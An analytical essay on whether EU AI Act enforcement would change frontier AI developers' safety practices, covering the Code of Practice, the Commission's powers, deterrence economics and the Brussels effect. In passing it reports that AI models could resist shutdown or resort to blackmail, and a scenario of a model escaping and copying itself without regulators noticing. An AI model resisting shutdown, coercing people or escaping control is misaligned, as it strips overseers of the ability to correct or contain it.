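# Would EU AI Act enforcement change frontier developers' safety practices?

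## What the law demands and what a counterfactual effect is

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The heaviest duties in that chapter apply to providers of the most capable models, mainly frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

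The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises frontier developers and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine a developer or have its model taken off the EU market. But most frontier developers already had a safety framework (a written policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models), and they face other laws and pressures. So a developer's compliance now is weak evidence that the Act caused it, and even weaker evidence that enforcement did. Finding out what enforcement adds requires knowing what the law demands and defining "adds".

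### Which models carry the extra duties

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, gives the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

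A company couldn't tell from that definition alone whether its model is covered, so the Act also sets a numerical threshold. Under *Article 51* (European Commission's consolidated text), a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure how much computing went into training. The Commission can change this threshold. It can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts.

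A provider can contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite the computing used to train it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Whether or not it does so, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. So the duty to notify can arise during training.

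It is unclear how many companies the threshold covers. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) put about 33 models above it in July 2025, whereas the experts who drafted the accompanying Code of Practice had assumed 5 to 15 providers. One provider can have several models, so the gap between these figures is smaller than it looks. The drafters were still worried, and in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. This uncertainty hardly matters for frontier developers, because CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, already placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the covered models.

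The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the law also covers companies established outside the EU, and it counts offering access through an API as placing a model on the market. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others. However, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

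### What Articles 53 and 55 require

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

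Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from developing, selling or using the model. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

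Article 55's list of duties is short and contains no numbers. It sets no maximum level of risk and no minimum amount of testing. Much of what the duty requires in practice depends on the meaning of "state of the art" and "adequate", and a company reading those terms in 2025 had no case law to guide it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts wrote it over eleven months, with more than 1,000 participants from companies, governments, universities and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the one on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European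 Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

Under the safety chapter, a signatory (a provider that has signed the Code or one or more of its chapters) first writes a framework. The framework sets out how the signatory will assess risks, which capability levels ("tiers") trigger which safeguards, and when it expects its models to pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The signatory must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. At least once a year, the signatory checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, and records any instances where it has not.

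Next come the risks themselves. Every signatory must consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- offensive cyber operations
- harmful manipulation

The developer must also look for other risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it develops scenarios, runs evaluations that are at least state of the art, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate". The evaluations must include open-ended testing, because a fixed set of test questions tends to miss behaviour that nobody expected.

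Independent external evaluators must also take part. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions: the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or the signatory could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could cover many cases while few qualified evaluators exist. After release, unless the similarly-safe exception applies, the signatory must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the chapter's conditions, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

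Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If they are not, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and where necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. This is the strictest rule in the chapter, but the signatory itself sets the level of risk that counts as acceptable. It can also revise its framework, as long as it logs how and why and sends the AI Office the new version. CSET's view that setting the criteria in advance prevents a provider from loosening them just before a release therefore seems somewhat too strong.

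For security, the signatory similarly states a Security Goal, specifying the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and criminal groups, and then takes measures to meet that goal. It may replace the measures listed in the chapter with others that achieve the same objective. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

The results go into a Model Report, which the company sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. It can send the report up to 15 business days later if it has provided an interim version and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. It also describes how the company decided to proceed and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.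 The company generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. Companies publish summaries only where a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary, a limit that CSET criticises. Outside researchers who study the law's effects therefore see much less than the AI Office does.

When something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

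| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Finally, the chapter requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring the board that these arrangements work. To be sure of meeting this measure, a company would give the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this allocation because it most needs clarification. So more than a year after the Code appeared, companies could still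 reasonably disagree about what it required.

### What signing changes in law

Signing the Code changes less than commentators often suggest, because the duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind a provider either way. A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request). A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

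Signing the Code gives a developer an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, though the Commission may still decide that the developer has not shown this. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that whoever follows the Code complies with the Act, but the Act's articles reserve that presumption for harmonised standards.

Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The law does not specify whether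 they should raise or lower the fine, so a broken commitment could presumably count against a signatory.

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but the Code is not part of the Act, so a signatory that skips one of the Code's measures has not automatically broken the law. The Commission would have to argue that the lapse also breaches Article 53 or 55. This matters most for the go/no-go rule, because Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not expressly ban them from releasing a model whose risks they themselves find unacceptable. The duty to mitigate may well imply such a ban, but someone would have to establish that it does.

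### The dates and the powers

Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026, a year after the first duties took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) called that year a grace period for working with the AI Office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the Office spent it receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change these dates.

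The dialogues continue, and the AI Office has described them as its preferred first tool. Behind them stand four formal powers.

The European Commission's mildest enforcement power is the request for information. *Article 91* lets it demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

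If the answers do not suffice, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows it to request access to the model through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers that host it, and can match any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider does not learn what the evaluators tried.

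Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission's third power is to request that a provider comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine. If a provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 93's clause on compliance names Article 53 and Article 54 (which covers the EU representatives of foreign providers) but omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission would apparently have to evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it could request a safety measure. Its alternative would be to go straight to restricting the model. Recital 164, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to enforcing "the obligations" through such requests without any exception, so the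 omission may be a drafting accident, but a provider's lawyers would surely raise it.

The implementing regulation also allows interim measures before any formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial review suggests an infringement, the Commission can issue a decision keeping a model off the market. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures, so a provider might contest their legal basis.

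Finally, *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that acted intentionally or negligently. Secondary sources disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring a request for information. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for that, 1% or €7.5 million. The article itself has a single ceiling, and its list of punishable conduct includes failing to answer an Article 91 request, answering it misleadingly and refusing access for an evaluation. For a company the size of Alphabet, where Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion, the difference is billions of euros. With a lower ceiling for ignoring requests, a provider could also find it cheaper to withhold proof of a breach than to hand it over.

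Before it fines anyone, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must act within five years of the conduct or, if the breach is continuing, within five years of its end. Each request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

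### Three states of the world

The counterfactual effect of enforcement is the difference between what a developer does under enforcement and what it would have done without it. "Without enforcement" can mean either that there is no AI Act or that the Act's duties exist but nobody has the power to enforce them. With enforcement, the duties exist and the Commission can investigate developers and fine them.

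The effect of the Act is the difference between the third state and the first, and the effect of enforcement is the difference between the third and the second. The effect of enforcement is usually smaller, because some companies obey a law simply because it is the law. The effect of the Act matters for deciding whether the EU should repeal it, while the effect of enforcement matters for deciding how many staff the AI Office should have. Treating enforcement as either present or absent is a simplification, because it comes in degrees and a power that the Commission never uses may gradually stop influencing companies.

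Suppose the law calls for ten safety practices. A developer would adopt six of them even without the Act, because its customers, its staff or other laws push it to. It adopts two more because the Act requires them and one more because the Commission can punish noncompliance, but it never adopts the tenth.

| State of the world (invented figures) | Practices in place | Added |
|---|---|---|
| No Act | 6 | – |
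| Duties without enforcement powers | 8 | 2 |
| Duties with enforcement | 9 | 1 |

Suppose the Act requires ten practices and a company follows nine of them. If the company would have followed six without the Act, and eight with the Act but no enforcement, then the Act's effect is three practices and enforcement's effect is one. An auditor would find nine of the ten practices in place, but would find the same if the company had adopted all nine voluntarily, so the audit result alone can't show either effect.

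We can observe only one row of such a table at a time, and in practice we cannot observe the upper two at all. From August 2025 to August 2026, duties were in force without enforcement powers, as in the second state, but every developer knew when the powers would begin, and a breach that continued past that date could be punished. Developers may therefore have done some of what they did that year with enforcement in mind. This is the regulatory shadow, meaning the influence of a rule, or of the prospect of its enforcement, on conduct that no authority has yet acted against. The months before August 2025 don't isolate the first state either, because the Act had been law since 2024.

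Suppose the invented developer adopts its ninth practice in March 2026 because its lawyers expect scrutiny from August. One researcher compares July 2026 with September 2026, sees no change, and concludes that enforcement did nothing. Another compares July 2025 with July 2026 and credits the practice to the duties. Both researchers have the facts right but miss the effect of enforcement, because it came before August.

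A before-and-after comparison can also overstate the effect of enforcement. If the developer adopts one of the six practices it would have adopted anyway only in September 2026, say after a break-in at a rival, the comparison would count it as an effect of enforcement. What a company would have done without the Act keeps changing after the Act begins, as models become more capable and incidents happen.

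### Four kinds of outcome

Another weakness of counting practices is that it gives them all equal weight. A new section in a report would count as much as a three-month delay to a release. Four kinds of outcome need separate treatment.

Documents, such as safety frameworks, Model Reports and training summaries, are the easiest to change and observe. Internal processes are what the company does before it writes those documents, such as how long it tests a model, who outside the company gets access, and whether the person who monitors risk can overrule the person who ships the product. Costly decisions sacrifice revenue or a lead over competitors by delaying a model, restricting who may use it, or pausing its training. Harm avoided is the purpose of the law and the hardest to measure, because the worst harms are rare and an accident that did not happen leaves no record.

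One kind of change does not guarantee the next. In paper compliance, a company produces every required document without changing how it builds, tests, secures or releases its models. A company can also test more thoroughly but release on the same day as before. It can even delay a model without preventing any harm, if a competitor offers the same capability in the meantime.

The law also gives regulators more control over some of the four than others. The AI Office can obtain documents through requests for information and can partly check the quality of a company's testing through evaluations. Costly decisions are harder to control. The Commission can force one by restricting a model, but they usually depend on the go/no-go rule, which applies risk criteria that the developer wrote. A developer that sets loose enough criteria may comply with every measure in the chapter without ever having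 to hold back a model.

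## Theory: when the threat of a penalty changes behaviour

Economists usually explain the effect of penalties with the model in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money elsewhere. People may therefore break the law because they stand to gain more or lose less than others, even if their motives are ordinary. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as violent crime, so it is reasonable to apply it to a company that skips a safety duty.

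Suppose that an offence brings in *Y*, that the authorities punish it with probability *p*, and that the punishment hurts as much as losing a sum of money *f*. The offender's expected utility is then

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the utility of a given amount of money. For a large company facing a moderate fine, we can treat utility as proportional to money, which reduces the formula to Y − p × f. What a developer gains by skipping a safety practice is the cost of the practice, *c*. It therefore skips the practice if c is more than p × f and adopts it if c is less.

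The Commission can also take a model off the EU market, so a developer faces two possible punishments. If *F* is the fine, *q* is the probability of losing the market and *M* is what that market is worth, the developer adopts a practice it would not otherwise adopt when

c < p × F + q × M

Here c is the net cost of the practice, after subtracting its direct benefits to the developer, such as fewer break-ins. If c is negative, the developer would adopt the practice even without a law.

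Strictly speaking, p and q are the amounts by which the practice lowers the two probabilities. Vague duties therefore weaken the incentive to comply, because a developer that tries to comply may still be fined. Suppose a developer that skips outside testing has a 20% chance of a $600 million fine, while one that does the testing still has a 5% chance because nobody is sure what "adequate" means. The testing lowers the chance of a fine by 15 percentage points, which saves $90 million in expected fines. It would save $120 million if it removed the risk entirely.

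### Break-even probabilities

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which Christoph specifies as turnover in the preceding financial year. The choice of year matters a lot for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts revenue for the twelve months to 30 September 2026 at $35 billion. The maximum fine would be about $138 million on the 2025 figure and $1.05 billion on the twelve-month figure.

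If "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, as seems natural, a fine on Anthropic in December 2026 could not exceed $138 million. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 instead. Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the ceiling would rise to about $1.5 billion even if the fourth quarter only matched the third. The Commission has five years to act, so it can easily wait until 2027.

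OpenAI has not gone public, and its figures are less firm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a run rate, which extends the current pace of sales over twelve months. For a growing company, this overstates the past year's revenue. If we use the run rate as turnover, OpenAI's maximum fine is about $1.5 billion.

A hypothetical fine of $600 million lies between these figures. With that fine, a practice costing $50 million pays for itself if the probability of a penalty is at least about 8% (50 divided by 600), while a delay costing $300 million requires a probability of at least 50%.

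| Fine | Basis | Break-even for a $50 million practice | Break-even for a $300 million delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $138 million | 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | 36% | never |
| $600 million | invented | 8% | 50% |
| $1.05 billion | 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 | 5% | 29% |
| $1.5 billion | 3% of OpenAI's run rate in November 2026 | 3% | 20% |

Delaying a model's release could easily cost a developer $300 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, a two-week delay would reduce revenue by about $250 million, though the company would save some computing costs and might make some of the sales later.

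The least expensive practices should therefore change first. At a penalty probability of 10%, a developer facing the hypothetical fine would write the missing documents, name a risk officer and pay for more testing, but it would not delay the release. If researchers find new documents but no delayed releases, enforcement may still be working as the model predicts for a modest threat.

The threat of losing the market could change this. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), so the EU's share must be smaller. Suppose the EU market is worth $4 billion in profit to a developer. A 1% chance of losing it then has the same expected cost as a 6.7% chance of the $600 million fine. If the chance of the fine is 20%, a 4.5% chance of also losing the market would be enough to make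 the $300 million delay worthwhile.

Developers probably would not put the probability even that high. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are harsh, and the Commission may be similarly reluctant to remove a leading model that European businesses use. Fortune (2026) quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum on a US government order against Anthropic in June 2026. He thought that Europe had no real alternative of its own, and guessed that OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. If he is right, an order against one company can lead all the others to assume a higher probability of facing one themselves.

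In Becker's model, an offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size (p × f), so a government can save money by catching few offenders and punishing them severely. The AI Act limits that strategy by capping fines at 3%. Once fines reach the cap, any further deterrence from fines has to come from a higher probability, which depends partly on how many people the AI Office employs.

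Raising the probability of a penalty deters risk-seeking offenders more than raising its size. Frontier developers may be risk-seeking. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power and other infrastructure that could total $807 billion, and that it must pay for some of this infrastructure even if it doesn't use it. Frequent moderate fines might deter companies that take such risks more than a rare enormous fine would.

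### Detection, reputation and people

The probability of a penalty is the product of several probabilities. Someone must notice the breach, the Commission must prove it, and the fine must survive in court. If the chances are 30%, 50% and 80% (again invented), then p is 12%. That is high enough to justify the $50 million practice but far too low to justify the $300 million delay.

Noticing the breach is probably the hardest part, because the AI Office gets much of its information from developers' reports. It can easily tell when a Model Report is missing but will struggle to tell when one lacks substance. The Code of Practice calls for companies to give the people who oversee risk enough resources and some independence. A post on the AI Futures blog, written before enforcement began, predicts that regulators will find it hard to tell from outside whether a company follows the spirit of this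 rule. It also notes that if a model escaped and began copying itself, the authorities would have no obvious way to find out unless the developer told them.

This makes documents even more likely to change first, since they are cheap to produce and easy to check. If a practice costs $50 million and outsiders cannot see it, skipping it might carry only a 2% chance of a penalty. With a $600 million fine, the expected penalty is $12 million, so the developer saves money by skipping the practice.

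Employees could report infringements that the AI Office cannot see. Article 87 applies the EU's existing whistleblower directive to infringements of the Act, so AI Futures seems too pessimistic in complaining that the Act gives whistleblowers no new protection. However, the directive may not help staff in California much.

The reputational damage from a finding of infringement can cost a developer more than the fine. Five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. If a finding drove away 2% of $35 billion in annual sales, the company would lose $700 million in revenue.

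Developers care about their reputation even without a regulator. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. The more a developer fears this, the more safety practices it adopts without enforcement, and the less enforcement can add. However, a developer has too little reason to prevent an accident that would also hurt its rivals, because it doesn't bear their losses. A fine can supply some of the missing incentive.

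The model also treats a company as one person making one calculation. In practice, a safety team that wants two more weeks of testing has to persuade the people who want to ship. A legal duty gives the team an argument that works even if nobody agrees on how dangerous the AI model is, and it gives the company's lawyers a reason to take the team's side. This could change a decision even when the expected fine is tiny. The duty also requires a safety team to exist, and AI Futures expects companies without safety officers to appoint them because of the Code.

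Some developers also have aims other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. By law, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the prospectus discloses that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. So a costly delay is not in itself evidence that the threat of a penalty deterred a developer. But thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and a duty to balance interests leaves a board with a lot of discretion.

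### A standard that rises with the best developer

The analysis so far assumes a fixed duty that the developer decides whether to meet. The Code's duties are less fixed, because it requires evaluations and several other practices to be "at least state-of-the-art". The AI Futures blog reads this to mean roughly that each frontier developer must do at least as well as its peers. Its writers hope this will work as a ratchet, letting the EU make every developer copy an improvement that one of them has made.

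Suppose developer A starts testing its models for six weeks while developer B still tests for two. B was complying before, but its two weeks may now fall short of the standard. If its chance of a $600 million fine rises from zero to 10%, and four more weeks of testing would cost $50 million, B will also test for six weeks, because the expected fine of $60 million exceeds the cost. Enforcement has changed only B's behaviour, so a researcher who studied only the developer with the best practices would find no effect.

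The AI Office might fail to turn one developer's voluntary safety improvements into requirements for others. A developer that expects a voluntary experiment to become a permanent duty may not try it, although a leading developer may welcome a duty that raises its rivals' costs. The AI Office would also learn of some improvements only from confidential reports, so it would have to demand similar work from other companies without revealing trade secrets.

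A bigger limitation is that the state-of-the-art requirement applies to how developers test and estimate risk, while each signatory decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The requirement could therefore bring every signatory's testing up to the level of the best without changing their release decisions.

Enforcement could stop safety standards from falling even if it doesn't raise them. AI Futures notes that safety frameworks were originally voluntary and self-enforced, and that even Anthropic, which it thinks takes its framework relatively seriously, had already backed away from one commitment when that commitment became inconvenient. If enforcement makes a developer keep a practice it would otherwise have dropped, it has changed the outcome even though nothing visibly changes.

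### Whether the EU's leverage will last

Both the fine and the threat of losing the market depend on developers wanting to sell their models. The AI Futures writers expect sales to matter less to companies as they approach AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They argue that the most capable models will become much more expensive to run without becoming much better at everyday tasks, so selling access will make less commercial sense. Developers will also be able to use the same computing power to run those models internally and speed up their own AI research. The writers therefore expect developers to release fewer of their best models in Europe.

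A model that never reaches the EU market generally needs no Model Report, so the AI Office would usually get no report on the models the paper treats as most worrying. A developer's own risk forecasts might give the Office indirect evidence that a secret model exists. The maximum fine would also fall with the developer's revenue, and the developer could refuse to pay on national security grounds or leave the EU. The paper puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing power below 7%, so developers do not particularly need its data centres. Many employ researchers in Europe, but the paper predicts that this will stop mattering once AI systems can do the research.

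They counter their own argument by saying that much of what developers build for the Code would persist. A company has no reason to throw away its threat models (descriptions of how its systems could cause harm) because a regulator has lost power over it, and its security measures would not automatically disappear. A company that grows afraid of its own models might rely on its safety team even more, and some companies would keep working with outside evaluators. The documents would also be ready if the US government suddenly asked for them.

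This reply is stronger for some practices than for others. Suppose a security system costs $50 million to build and $10 million a year to maintain. If the fine is $600 million, the system is worth building when the chance of a penalty is 8%, but worth maintaining for another year when the chance is less than 2%. Threat models are also cheap to keep, although they become outdated as models improve. Outside testing costs money again with each new model. A delay costs the full amount every time, so past delays don't make later ones cheaper. If enforcement weakened, companies would therefore mostly keep the cheap practices and the expensive ones they had already paid for.

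The 2026 figures do not yet show developers losing interest in sales. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter and made its first operating profit, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to an unnamed source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The maximum fine rises with revenue. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts also needs customers to help pay for them, so it is unlikely to abandon product sales soon.

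Other figures fit the AI Futures argument better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, a $1.5 billion fine would equal less than two weeks of losses. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and investments in June, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, so a $1.05 billion fine would take less than 1% of it. Developers that can absorb fines of this size might treat them as one more cost of getting to AGI first.

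There is also some evidence of the predicted shift towards internal use. thezvi reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. But a company can do this while still selling its models. The EU would then have plenty of leverage over the models on its market but little legal power over a stronger model that stays inside the company. Larger fines would not fix that, because the Act would have to cover more internal use than it does now.

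### Whether enforcement could make models less safe

The model assumes that enforcement adds only practices that are improvements or at least do no harm. Critics can object that the people who write reports for the AI Office would often be testing models instead. If ten members of a hundred-person safety team write reports full-time, the company loses a tenth of its capacity for other safety work unless it hires replacements. A company with $132 billion can afford to hire, but experts in testing frontier models are scarce. Christoph warns that enforcement could produce paperwork that satisfies the law without giving anyone useful safety information.

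The AI Futures blog argues that if companies had to finish a Model Report before every release, they would press their safety teams to write something quick and uninformative. The Code can instead allow about three weeks after release for the full report, which the blog argues is better for transparency. The extra time should improve the reports, but it does not reduce the hours they take, and it means the AI Office sees the full case for a model's safety only after customers have the model.

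Some compliance documents are a better use of a developer's time than others. A company that has to describe in detail how its model could help someone attack a power grid may notice a test it forgot to run. It learns much less from rewriting an existing report in the AI Office's preferred format. The deterrence model gives some reason to worry, because it predicts that a developer facing a weak threat will choose whichever kind of document is cheaper to produce.

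Enforcement could also make internal records less candid. The Commission can demand documents, so an engineer who writes "we are not ready to release this" may be creating evidence against the company. If such a memo raises the chance of a $600 million fine from 5% to 15%, it adds $60 million in expected fines, and the company's lawyers have a good reason to ask staff to discuss the matter by phone. The safety team and anyone investigating an accident would then lack a record they may need.

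EU enforcement adds to the pressure on developers to be careful about what they write, but that pressure already exists. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, and American courts can make companies hand over internal documents in such cases. The Commission also makes hiding information risky, since it can fine a company for false or incomplete answers and test the model itself, but it cannot demand a memo that nobody wrote.

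Anthropic's prospectus also suggests that legal duties can make a company disclose more. In it, the company warns investors that AI models could resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, which it would be unlikely to say in an advertisement. But a long list of possible harms doesn't show how likely the company thinks they are, and thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly. The AI Office would need to reward frank estimates of risk, for instance by treating a company more leniently if it reports a bad test result than if the Office has to discover it.

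A further objection is that fear of penalties could weaken Europe's defences against cyberattacks. Models that can find weaknesses in software help attackers, but they also help the people who protect hospitals, banks and power grids. If developers release such models later in Europe to avoid penalties, European defenders may face attackers who already use similar tools.

Delayed releases could leave European cyber defenders at a disadvantage, but developers can give defenders access without a general release. The Portugal Post (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos, a model that can identify software vulnerabilities. Giving one agency access is far from giving it to every hospital and bank, so the objection is still partly valid. The harm depends on why a model arrives late and who else has it. European defenders lose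 nothing relative to others when a developer withholds a model from everyone because it considers the model dangerous. But if attackers can already use an equally capable model from elsewhere, a delay that affects only Europe leaves its defenders worse off.

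## Theory: how one jurisdiction's rule reaches global operations

In the deterrence model, a developer either adopts a safety practice or skips it, but a developer that sells in many countries can also adopt it in only some of them. The Commission controls access only to the EU market, so the effect of enforcement on users in Brazil, or on the staff who train a model in California, depends on whether the developer finds it cheaper to extend the practice to the rest of its business or to limit it to the EU.

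### Bradford's five conditions

The law professor Anu Bradford gave the usual explanation in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The EU regulates only its own market, but a multinational company often prefers one standard to several, so it applies the strictest one everywhere. This is the de facto Brussels effect. It doesn't require other governments to cooperate, although some later copy the EU's rules (the de jure effect).

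Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) sets out when this happens, and she restated the conditions as a list of five in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021):

- a consumer market so large that companies cannot afford to leave it
- regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and powers to make rules work
- the political will to set strict rules
- a target that cannot easily move elsewhere
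- a product or process that a company cannot cheaply divide by region

The condition about moving explains why the EU has more influence over consumer goods than over finance. Capital can go to another country when rules become burdensome, but consumers stay where they live, so a company that wants German users has to follow the rules that apply in Germany. AI is a mixed case because European customers can't easily leave, but a developer can choose where to train its models, and one that no longer depended on sales could ignore European customers.

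Bradford thinks divisibility best explains why companies follow one rule worldwide in some areas and not in others. Sometimes the law prevents a company from dividing its operations. Two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so an authority that blocks a merger in its own market stops it everywhere. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when a company builds privacy protections into the core of a product. Making two versions may also sacrifice too much in economies of scale. And some companies that could afford two versions keep one because they don't want customers elsewhere to think that Europeans get better treatment.

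Unlike a merger, a model release can go ahead in the United States while the Commission keeps the model off the EU market. The Brussels effect for frontier AI therefore has to come from technology, cost or reputation. The effect also depends on the EU rule requiring more than the developer would do anyway.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too, which pays when

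R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

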